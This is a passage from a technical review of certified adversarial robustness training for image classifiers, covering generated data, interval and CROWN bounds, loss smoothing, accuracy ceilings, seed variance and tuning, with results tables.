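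Their certified accuracy beat the best earlier results by more than 5 points, but those results came from other people's methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they removed the labels from a large set of extra training images and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy, within a point of the gain with labels. This agrees with the theory that robustness needs more inputs but hardly any more labels.

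Work on deterministic certificates has mostly turned to generated images instead, which are much easier to get.

### Up to ten million generated images

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues ran the broadest study, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. They used up to 10 million images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set, and tested four architectures that limit how fast the scores can change. ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet certify in the ℓ∞ norm. LOT, which has orthogonal convolutions, and GloroNet, a version of the LiResNet described earlier, certify in the ℓ2 norm.

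Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, of which 70% were generated and 30% real. A larger pool of generated images therefore adds no compute. It only means that the network sees each image less often. These are certified test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the largest networks:

| Network | Radius | Epochs | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
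| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1,600 | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
| SortNet, with dropout | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3,000 | 39.72 | 41.23 | 40.35 | 41.32 |
| SortNet, without dropout | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 6,000 | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| LOT-L | ℓ2 36/255 | 600 | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet-L | ℓ2 36/255 | 2,400 | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

The first million extra images raise certified accuracy by 1.5 to 5.3 points, and the next nine million add almost nothing. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration once and estimate that a different random seed or a small change of settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. Most of the gains are well above that, but the differences between 1, 5 and 10 million images are not.

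In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues cite this study for the claim that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated samples, but the study's tables contradict this. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises both from 1 to 5 million samples and from 5 to 10 million in only four of the 27 combinations of network, size and training time. We would expect four or five if the three results for each combination were in random order.

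Generated images also made longer training worthwhile. When LOT-L was trained for 600 epochs instead of 200, its certified accuracy went from 64.53% to 64.39% without generated images, while the best result with them rose from 67.58% to 69.05%. A 200-epoch run draws only 7 million generated images, so it could not have used the full pool of 10 million.

On CIFAR-100, extra data raised LOT-L's certified accuracy from 32.92% to 36.56% and GloroNet-L's from 36.41% to 38.90%, but ℓ∞-dist Net's by only about one percentage point. SortNet without dropout had the largest gain in the study, from a low 9.20% to 17.28%.

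### Data instead of dropout

Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training to curb overfitting. Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet both with and without it, and the comparison shows how a shortage of data can pass for something else. Certified test accuracies, again at ℓ∞ 8/255:

| SortNet | Epochs | No generated images (%) | Best with generated images (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
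| With dropout | 3,000 | 39.72 | 41.32 | 1.60 |
| With dropout | 6,000 | 39.05 | 40.70 | 1.65 |
| Without dropout | 3,000 | 37.44 | 41.71 | 4.27 |
| Without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50 | 41.78 | 5.28 |

Dropout raises certified accuracy by more than 2 points when training uses only real images, but lowers it slightly when generated images are added. At 3,000 epochs, removing dropout widened the gap between natural training and test accuracy from 4.16 to 12.89 points, so the network without it was clearly overfitting.

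Someone tuning SortNet on real images would have kept dropout, which held the gap to about 4 points by limiting how well the network fit the training data. From that small gap, they would have wrongly concluded that more data could help little. Some of the regularization in this network was therefore a response to too little data, which is the indirect effect described in the introduction.

The table also shows that the 5.28-point gain overstates the benefit of the extra data, because it compares a well-regularized network with an under-regularized one. The best result with generated images, 41.78%, is 2.06 points above the best result without them and only 1.39 points above the 40.39% reported in the original SortNet paper.

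### Which errors does the data remove?

Generated data reduced misclassification in one network and enlarged the margins of correct predictions in another.

For LOT-L, natural accuracy rose from 76.62% to 81.42%, about as much as certified accuracy, so the share of images classified correctly but not certified stayed at 12%. For SortNet without dropout, that share fell from 18.3% to 13.0%, while natural accuracy hardly changed (54.81% to 54.75%). Its whole gain in certified accuracy came from larger margins on unseen images. The theory of unlabelled data specifically predicts this kind of gain.

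Altstidl and colleagues found that the improvement in certified accuracy correlates with how much the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks. They measured this gap on natural rather than certified accuracy, and the two gaps must behave quite differently for SortNet. The correlation still fits the sample-complexity diagnosis, under which extra data should help most where a network overfits most.

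The gap between training and test accuracy may also explain why the gains stop. With enough generated images, the gap mostly disappears in all four architectures. LOT-L then classifies 81% of test images correctly, so its natural accuracy on the training data can't be much higher, and it must be failing to fit nearly a fifth of that data. It now underfits rather than overfits, so more images of the same kind can't help much, but changes that improve fit should. Altstidl and colleagues did find that less regularization, longer training and larger networks all helped once they had added generated data, though size added little. Going from the smallest LOT network to the largest, which has four times as many layers, raised certified accuracy by 0.6 points without generated images and by 1.0 with them.

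### Larger gains in larger networks

Hu and colleagues, who introduced the CHORD layers, gained more from generated data. Adding generated images to the real ones raised their final network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.2% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.0% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100.

These gains of 9 and 11 points are about three or four times as large as GloroNet-L's. The two networks belong to the same family, but GloroNet-L has 18 blocks of only 256 channels and lacks the eight large dense layers. A network with more capacity seems to gain more from extra data, but the recipes also differ, so capacity may not explain the whole difference.

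Some outside information also got into the data, because Hu and colleagues removed poor images by scoring each one with a classifier pre-trained on 940 million other photographs and discarding the lowest fifth. With an equal mix of real and generated images, this filter added only 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so most of the gain does not depend on it.

Two newer networks show how the gain varies with the radius. BRONet comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, and LipNeXt is the design that Hu and colleagues scaled to billions of parameters. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, without and then with generated images, at ℓ2 radii:

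| Dataset | Network | Natural | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million parameters | 81.6 → 87.2 | 70.6 → 78.3 | 57.2 → 67.4 | 42.5 → 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 → 88.2 | 73.2 → 79.2 | 58.8 → 68.0 | 43.3 → 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | 54.3 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 49.1 | 29.1 → 37.7 | 20.3 → 27.2 |
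| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 57.4 → 62.1 | 44.1 → 51.2 | 31.9 → 38.5 | 22.2 → 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, extra data helps more as the certification radius grows. LipNeXt gains 3 points of natural accuracy, 6 points of certified accuracy at the smallest radius and nearly 12 at the largest. We would expect this if robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. On CIFAR-100, the gains in points don't grow steadily with the radius, but they do grow as a fraction of the starting accuracy.

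With 512 million parameters and generated training images, LipNeXt reaches a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.2% on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255. Generated data also raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 37.6% to 40.7%, even though ImageNet has about 25 times as many real images as CIFAR-10.

Extra images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 12 points with no increase in capacity. Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to fit their training data, and they use Rademacher complexity to show that a low-capacity model class cannot reduce the training margin loss below a certain level. If lack of capacity were the main limit with 50,000 images, adding more should have helped much less, unless the added images were easier to fit.

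### Are generated images just easier?

To explain their gains from generated images, Hu and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network that underfits uses much of its capacity on hard training images, such as outliers and images close to the decision boundary. Generated images are easier on average, so mixing them in leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. As evidence, they report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

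If this explanation is right, the gains from generated data support a diagnosis of over-regularization, or at least of underfitting, rather than one of sample complexity.

Training on generated images alone gave 75.4% on CIFAR-10, 6 points better than training on real images alone. This is surprising, because the generated images imitate the real ones. The generated images may be easier. Another possibility is that the generator supplies a far greater variety of images, even if each is slightly worse. Mixing in real images gave better results than generated images alone, so easier images cannot be the whole explanation.

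Altstidl and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the idea that easier images explain the gains. Generated images made up 70% of their batches whether the pool held 50,000 or 1 million, so the share of easy images stayed constant and only the number of distinct images changed. Certified accuracy still rose as the pool grew. Prach and Lampert's subsets support the same conclusion, since the images they added were real and no easier than the rest. Easier images may well contribute to the gains, especially in networks that underfit, but the number of distinct images clearly matters too.

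One could directly test whether hard images waste capacity by removing the hardest real images from the training set without replacing them. A rise in certified test accuracy would indicate that they do.

### Why not 22 points?

With generated images added to the training set, Altstidl and colleagues saw certified accuracy rise by at most 5.3 points, and Hu and colleagues saw it rise by about 9 on CIFAR-10. Both gains are smaller than a rate of 5 points per doubling would give. Adding a million generated images to 50,000 real ones multiplies the training set by 21, which is 4.4 doublings, so at that rate certified accuracy should rise by about 22 points.

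The flattening of the logistic curve used above explains little of this, since the curve still predicts a gain of 19 points from a starting point of 62%.

A second possibility is that generated images improve accuracy less than real ones. The generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so its images can add only the assumptions about how photographs vary that are built into its architecture and training. By the 5-point rule, LOT-L's gain of 4.7 points equals a little less than one doubling, so a million or more generated images helped about as much as 45,000 new real ones would have. For Hu and colleagues' network, the figure is about 120,000. These rough estimates assume that the rule holds for those networks, which nobody has checked.

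The third possibility is that the networks lack the capacity, or the training time, to use more data. The most useful evidence comes from Prach and Lampert, who trained on subsets of a million generated images, for 3,000 epochs each, and compared their 1-Lipschitz networks with randomized smoothing. The gains of the 1-Lipschitz networks eventually diminished, while those of randomized smoothing continued. Both methods used the same images, so the images still contained information that the 1-Lipschitz networks failed to use. Randomized smoothing puts no Lipschitz constraint on the network it trains, which suggests that the 1-Lipschitz networks lacked capacity. The larger gains of Hu and colleagues' bigger network, and the better results that Altstidl and colleagues got from longer training, are also consistent with a lack of capacity or training time.

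Differences between architectures can't be the main reason, because Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks levelled off as well. Architecture could still contribute, since the 5-point rule comes from their networks and not from LOT or SortNet.

Image quality and network capacity probably both matter, but the published results don't separate their effects. The 5-point rule therefore still applies only to real images. A clean test would be to train networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 plus several hundred thousand new labelled photographs.

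### Adversarial training keeps improving

Adding generated data keeps improving adversarially trained networks past the point where it stops helping certifiably trained ones. Altstidl and colleagues cite *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), in which Gowal and colleagues increased the number of generated images from 1 million to 100 million. This raised accuracy under attack by 2.65 points for one network and 2.52 points for a larger one.

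That is only about 0.4 points per doubling, so the returns are small there too. Even at that rate, going from 1 million to 10 million images should have added about 1.3 points of certified accuracy, but the average change across the ten networks that Altstidl and colleagues trained longest was 0.02 points. Random variation could cancel out a gain of 1.3 points in one network, but it is very unlikely to do so in the average of ten.

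Altstidl and colleagues suggest that this happens because training and test loss converge in 1-Lipschitz networks as the data grows. Adversarial training doesn't limit the network in the same way, and Schmidt and colleagues found a large gap between its training and test performance, so extra data can help much more.

Brau and colleagues report that the most accurate adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), needed 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. The same work predicts that accuracy will level off at around 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

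### Did generated data break interval-bound training?

All the deterministic results so far come from Lipschitz-type networks. The only evidence for networks trained on interval bounds is a short appendix experiment by Altstidl and colleagues, who trained with MTL-IBP, the mixture of attack loss and IBP loss described earlier, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. With α = 0.5 and 260 epochs, certified accuracy fell from 35.08% without generated images to 32.04% with 100,000, 0.34% with 500,000, and zero with 5 or 10 million. Lowering α to 0.05 did not help. They conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data.

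(Their table labels the lower set of figures as natural accuracy and the higher set as certified. Certified accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy, so the labels must be the wrong way round.)

The natural accuracies cast doubt on that conclusion. As certified accuracy fell to zero, natural accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.82%, above the 91.27% that standard training reached in CTBENCH. A network that underfits because its loss is too strict should have low natural accuracy. These networks behave as if they had trained with no robust loss at all. The verifier didn't cause the zeros either, because Altstidl and colleagues report that many of the runs with 0% certified accuracy finished quickly, as an attack that needs little compute had already found adversarial examples for the images.

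Doubling the number of epochs delayed the collapse. The next table sorts six of the runs with α = 0.5 by epochs per 100,000 images in the combined pool of real and generated data. An asterisk marks results that cover only the test images the verifier finished within 24 hours.

| Epochs | Generated images | Epochs per 100,000 images | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
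| 520 | 200,000 | 208 | 57.34 | 33.05 |
| 260 | 100,000 | 173 | 57.70 | 32.04 |
| 260 | 200,000 | 104 | 66.04* | 21.07* |
| 520 | 500,000 | 95 | 68.63* | 17.57* |
| 520 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 79.10* | 0.54* |
| 260 | 500,000 | 47 | 79.31* | 0.34* |

Runs with similar ratios have similar results, even when one used twice as many generated images as the other. Across all 15 runs with α = 0.5, certified accuracy never rises as the ratio falls. If generated images were harmful in themselves, their number should matter more than this ratio.

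This pattern would appear if the code set the length of the phase in which the radius grows in proportion to the whole pool, while each epoch still covered only 50,000 images. With 500,000 generated images, the phase would take 11 times as long as with none. A phase of 80 epochs would become 880, and a run of 260 epochs would end far below the target radius. With 10 million generated images, the radius would stay close to zero, and the result would be an ordinary classifier with about 95% natural accuracy and no robustness. Unlike underfitting, which explains neither column of the table, this schedule would explain both, but only the code could confirm that it was used.

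The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence about whether interval-trained networks need more data. Even the drop of about a point with 50,000 generated images could come from a longer ramp that left less time at the full radius.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a corrected schedule, although it would take little work and bear directly on the two diagnoses. It would need to use a ramp of fixed length and measure certified accuracy on both training and test images. Generated data should help little at 8/255, where plain IBP seems to underfit, and more at 2/255 with MTL-IBP, which needed a stronger penalty against overfitting than IBP did.

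## What else could explain the lost accuracy?

Both diagnoses assume that gradient descent finds close to the best network the loss allows, and that a much more accurate robust classifier exists. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. The diagnoses also rest partly on differences of one or two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

### The paradox of tighter bounds

IBP's bounds are the loosest in common use. If loose bounds over-regularize a network, training on tighter ones should cost less accuracy.

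CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, is a tighter method. For each ReLU that can be on or off within the radius, it encloses the output between two straight lines. It then traces those lines back to the input, which preserves the dependence on shared inputs that IBP ignores. If the ReLU's input v lies between l and u, the lines are

upper line: u · (v − l) / (u − l)
lower line: v if u > |l|, otherwise 0

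In the two-neuron classifier from the introduction to interval bounds, only h₂ is in doubt. Its input x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its upper line is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.375. Since h₁ is always on, it equals x₁ + x₂, and the score difference satisfies

d ≤ −0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ − 0.125

The right-hand side is at most −0.25 within the radius, so CROWN certifies the input that IBP could not. The training loss on this input is 0.97 with IBP and 0.58 with CROWN, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47.

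Yet networks trained on tighter bounds often do worse. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with five bounding methods and certified it at a radius of 0.3. The table combines their results with two properties of the loss for each method, taken from *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* (Jovanović, 2022). Tightness here is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on a conventionally trained network. Unlike τ, which describes a network, it describes the bounding method.

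| Bounding method | Tightness | Loss continuous? | Loss highly sensitive to weights? | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | no | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | no | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | yes | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | yes | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals only for neurons in doubt and exact expressions for the rest. It is strictly tighter than IBP, so on any given network it certifies every input that IBP certifies. On the IBP-trained network, hBox would therefore have certified at least 86.8%, but training with hBox led to a network on which it certified only 83.7%. Better weights existed, and gradient descent did not find them. (These are test results, so a difference in generalization could account for part of the 3 points.)

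Jovanović and colleagues blame the shape of the loss. CROWN's lower line switches from 0 to v as u passes |l|, so a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. Balauca, Müller and colleagues illustrate this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) with the one-neuron network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound on y is w when w is positive and 1 otherwise.

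Suppose training minimizes this bound, starting at w = 0.5 with a step size of 0.2. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and then 0.1. The next step takes w to −0.1, where the loss jumps to 1 and the gradient is zero, so training is stuck. The gradient at w = 0.1 was the same as at w = 0.5 and did not reflect the jump. IBP's lower bound for this network is continuous in w and exact, so CROWN is not always tighter than IBP.

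The loss can also be highly sensitive to the weights, even where it has no jumps. The slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights of all earlier layers, and tracing the lines back to the input multiplies such slopes together. A small change in the weights can then change the gradient sharply, so each gradient is reliable only for a very short step.

### Smoothness and the radius

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the loss varied along each gradient step on CIFAR-10 for IBP, CROWN-IBP and CAP, which uses the same lines as DeepZ. The two tighter methods started with lower losses, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for CAP, compared with 1.64 for IBP. But as the training radius rose to 8/255, their losses varied much more than IBP's and ended higher.

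Lee and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the loss gradient can change from one step to the next. Each method's upper bound on a score has the form g · x + b, and two of the three terms in the limit depend on how g changes with the weights. In IBP, g is always zero, so those terms vanish. The actual change could be smaller than the limit, but the result agrees with their measurements.

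Their test results show where the paradox applies. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a small network, in per cent, with each method verifying its own network:

| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61 | 49.85 | 51.50 | 50.58 |
| 4/255 | 37.20 | 35.53 | 38.12 | 38.48 |
| 6/255 | 31.21 | 28.96 | 30.97 | 33.10 |
| 8/255 | 29.05 | 24.63 | 26.98 | 30.30 |
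| 16/255 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 17.93 | 22.13 |

The paradox does not appear at 2/255, where CAP beats IBP by 6.9 points. A loose verifier cannot explain that lead, because the IBP network's accuracy under attack was only 50.6%, lower than CAP's certified accuracy. The tighter methods fall behind as the radius grows.

Lee and colleagues' own method adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the final bound. This also tends to set many of the slopes to zero, which smooths the loss. On a deeper network at 8/255, the method reached 49.2% natural and 31.6% certified accuracy, against 40.5% and 29.1% for their IBP network. But that IBP baseline was weak. CTBENCH's IBP network reached 35.28% certified accuracy at the same radius, so better IBP training has raised certified accuracy more than this smoother, tighter loss did.

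### Smoothing the loss with noise

Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by keeping the tight bounds and changing how training uses them. Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over weights with added Gaussian noise:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of loss(θ + noise)

This average is continuous even where the loss jumps. In the one-neuron example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the smoothed loss a minimum at w ≈ 0.17. If a step overshoots to −0.1, the smoothed loss slopes down towards that minimum, so training can recover.

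Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so they tried two approximations. PGPE tries pairs of opposite random changes to the weights and moves towards the side with the lower loss. It needs no gradients, but some runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights, which only doubles the cost. The table gives certified test accuracies in per cent, with MN-BaB as the verifier and RGS for smoothing:

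| Dataset and radius | Network | IBP | CROWN | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | three-layer | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.88 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | five-layer | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | three-layer | 37.69 | 36.72 | 41.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | five-layer | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 |

On the three-layer networks, smoothing reverses the paradox. On CIFAR-10, PGPE raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 36.72% to 38.95% but lowered IBP's from 37.69% to 34.09%, so a generally better optimizer does not explain the reversal.

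It is less clear which defect of the loss the smoothing fixed. RGS only averages gradients, and the gradient on either side of a jump contains no information about the jump. In the one-neuron example, RGS would move past w = 0, as ordinary training does. Since RGS nevertheless did better than PGPE on CIFAR-10, sensitivity may have been a bigger obstacle than discontinuity. Noise in the weights can also improve generalization, and test accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish that effect from a better fit.

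The five-layer CIFAR-10 network provides some of the best evidence for over-regularization at 2/255. Replacing IBP's bounds with CROWN's raised certified accuracy by 7.8 points without smoothing, and smoothing added only 1.8 points more. A wider five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters, trained with smoothed CROWN bounds, reached 72.64% natural and 59.34% certified accuracy. CTBENCH's IBP network reached 67.49% and 55.99% with about 14 times as many parameters. CROWN training still takes too much compute for that larger network, so nobody has tested whether its accuracy would rise as much.

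### Telling "cannot fit" from "did not find"

When a network fits its training data badly, the loss or the architecture may rule out a better fit, or gradient descent may have missed one. Finding weights that give the same network a lower value of the same training loss would show that gradient descent missed a better solution. Failing to find such weights proves little, because they may exist but be hard to find.

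Starting from different weights is one way to check whether training missed a better solution. At 8/255, smoothed CROWN training of the five-layer network reached a certified accuracy of 25.25%. When Balauca and colleagues started the same training from IBP-trained weights, it reached 29.25%. This suggests that the first run missed better weights, but the second run started at 29.12%, so training may have barely changed its weights. The final training loss of each run would settle the question, but the paper does not report it.

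Balauca and colleagues suggest instead that CROWN's loss regularizes too little at this radius to make the network verifiable, but their own figures count against this. The network with 25.25% certified accuracy withstood attacks on only 25.93% of images, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most 0.7 points more. The network was not robust, which suggests that the problem lay in optimization or generalization.

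One can also construct the better weights by hand. A deeper network can copy a shallower one by using its extra layers, if they are wide enough, to pass values through unchanged. An identity layer after a ReLU doesn't change any interval, so the copy has the same IBP loss and the same certified accuracy. The lowest achievable IBP loss therefore cannot rise with depth. Mao and colleagues found that certified training accuracy under IBP falls as networks grow deeper than seven layers, and they attribute this to stronger regularization. But the fall must come mainly from gradient descent failing to find good weights, probably because deep networks start with such loose bounds.

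For the standard seven-layer network at 8/255, comparing the IBP loss of weights trained with different methods could reveal poor optimization. If an MTL-IBP network had a lower average IBP loss on the training images than the IBP-trained network, IBP training would have failed to minimize its own loss. This check would need no new training and no slow verifier. The usual remedies for poor optimization have not helped much so far. Kaulen and colleagues' search covered optimizers, learning rates and schedules but raised IBP's best certified accuracy at this radius by only 0.07 points.

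### Is there a ceiling in the data?

If images of different classes overlap, no classifier can label them all correctly. The lowest achievable error is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend this idea to robustness and calculate an upper limit on certified accuracy that does not depend on the classifier. The calculation has four steps:

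1. Estimate how densely each class fills the space of images. For CIFAR-10, they use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every known image and adds up the bumps.
2. Spread each class's density evenly over the perturbation box around every point.
3. Find the best classifier for the spread-out classes, and mark its decision boundary.
4. Count all the spread-out probability within one radius of the boundary as lost. Elsewhere, count the chance that the best guess is wrong.

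The resulting ceiling for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 67.49%. Zhang and Sun compare it with a best certified accuracy of 62.84% in 2023. Melis and colleagues have since reached about 65%, so if the ceiling were correct, certified training at this radius would have little room left to improve. Zhang and Sun put the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at no more than about 5%, so most of the 32.5 points between the ceiling and 100% come from requiring robustness.

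The formula appears to count the perturbation twice, once when it spreads the classes and again when it removes everything near the boundary. Suppose class A is uniform between 0 and 1, class B is uniform between 1.2 and 2.2, and the radius is 0.1. A threshold at 1.1 gives perfect robust accuracy. But after step 2 both classes extend to 1.1, so 2.5% of the probability lies within 0.1 of the boundary, and the formula gives a ceiling of 97.5%. A gap of two radii is enough for perfect robust accuracy, but the formula gives a ceiling of 100% only when the gap is at least four radii.

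The density estimate is a bigger problem. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network certified nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Certified images of different classes must then be at least 2 apart, so at least one colour value differs by 9/255 or more, which is over four times the radius of 2/255. With narrow enough bumps, the formula would find almost no overlap, and the ceiling would be close to 100%. The 32.5% must therefore come mostly from the width of the bumps. That width amounts to a guess about the regions between the known images, because 50,000 images provide very little information about those regions in 3,072 dimensions.

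Results under attack also make the ceiling hard to believe. Brau and colleagues report an adversarially trained network with 74% accuracy under attack at the usual radius of 8/255. Zhang and Sun's ceiling falls as the radius grows, so at 8/255 it must be below 67.49%. For both figures to be right, attacks would have to miss an existing adversarial example on more than 6% of test images. That is possible, but the attacks used in these tests are strong.

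Human vision is the simplest counterexample. A change of 2/255 in each colour value is almost invisible, so someone who recognizes the animal in a picture will recognize it in practically every permitted variant. People's robust accuracy should therefore be close to their ordinary accuracy, which is far above 67%.

Zhang and Sun reply to a related objection, that real classes are well separated, by pointing out that photographs lose information. In the CIFAR-10H relabelling project, over a third of the images received more than one label from human annotators. But a single dissenting annotator is enough to put an image in that group. If 49 of 50 people label an image "cat", the Bayes error on that image is about 2%, not 100%. Ambiguous images do limit accuracy somewhat, but the error they make unavoidable is probably much closer to the ordinary Bayes error than to 32.5%.

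A real ceiling would not explain poor training accuracy either, because a large enough network can memorize the labels of ambiguous training images. A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), considers a weaker requirement, that most points within the radius, rather than all of them, have the right label. The limit from Bayes error is then the same as the limit for full robustness within a much smaller radius.

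### How much do random seeds matter?

Certified accuracy can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network. At a radius of 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while natural accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. For networks trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the largest standard deviation in certified accuracy was 11.8 points.

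Le and Cao note that 28.9 points is more than the largest improvement in any of the 11 papers on certified robustness they surveyed, none of which reported confidence intervals. The comparison is misleading because they trained their own networks with ordinary cross-entropy, which does not control robustness. Networks with equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how large a perturbation their predictions withstand. Le and Cao also chose radii at which certified accuracy drops steeply, so small differences between networks have the largest effect. The MNIST radius of 0.007 is a fourteenth of the smaller standard benchmark radius.

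Certified training optimizes robustness directly, and its results vary far less. Kaulen and colleagues trained each of their best configurations with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. CTBENCH's repeated IBP runs on CIFAR-10 varied by similar amounts. Le and Cao's call for confidence intervals is still reasonable, since many differences between certified training methods are about this size.

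### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Tuning can matter much more than the seed. Every certified training method can trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method may only show that the networks were tuned to different points on similar trade-off curves. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the curves. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs each, varying all the important settings at once. They kept the networks that no other network beat on both accuracies, and certified a selection of them with α,β-CROWN.

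The table compares CTBENCH's CIFAR-10 results with one point from each of their curves. Each cell gives natural, then certified test accuracy, in per cent.

| Radius | Training | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
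| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

At 2/255, the results still support over-regularization as an explanation after better tuning. MTL-IBP beats IBP by 8.5 points of natural accuracy and 9.0 points of certified accuracy, and only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the best overall curve. CROWN-IBP also clearly beats IBP, and at this radius it did best when a larger share of its loss came from the tighter bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, that share had to fall almost to zero. The paradox therefore depends on the radius even after extensive tuning.

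At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead in natural accuracy shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.6, and all four methods contribute to the best overall curve. Most of the 5.8 points therefore came from poor tuning of IBP rather than from the lack of an attack term in its loss. But IBP's trade-offs improved largely because the ordinary loss was given more weight, which also weakens the bound-based loss. The tuned IBP network gains about 4 points of natural accuracy with almost the same certified accuracy, which still suggests some over-regularization at 8/255.

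On TinyImageNet, tuning raised SABR's natural accuracy from 30.58% to 40.61% and its certified accuracy from 20.96% to 28.86%. This improvement is many times the variation between seeds and as large as most of the gains attributed to new methods.

The searches may have missed some of the best loosely constrained networks because they ranked networks by a fast, incomplete verifier. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between that ranking and the final certified accuracies was only 0.33. Kaulen and colleagues also trained each configuration only once during the search, so lucky runs were more likely to end up on the curve.

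### Which differences are too small to count?

Altstidl and colleagues estimate that seeds and minor settings can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. In an early version of their study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), changing only the learning-rate schedule improved LOT's results by up to 1.12 points. Several comparisons that bear on the two diagnoses fall within this range:

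| Comparison | Change in certified accuracy (points) | What it might support |
|---|---|---|
| IBP network twice as wide, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | +0.33 | too little capacity |
| IBP network twice as wide, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | −0.19 | enough capacity |
| MTL-IBP instead of IBP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | +0.13 | over-regularization |
| Robust teacher added to CC-IBP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | +0.16 | over-regularization or poor generalization |
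| L1 penalty on IBP, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | +0.54 | overfitting |
| L1 penalty on IBP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | −0.92 | underfitting |
| L1 penalty on IBP, TinyImageNet at 1/255 | +0.78 | overfitting |
| Largest instead of smallest LOT network, real images only | +0.6 | too little capacity |
| Poor generated images removed, CIFAR-10 | +0.3 to +0.4 | value of better data |

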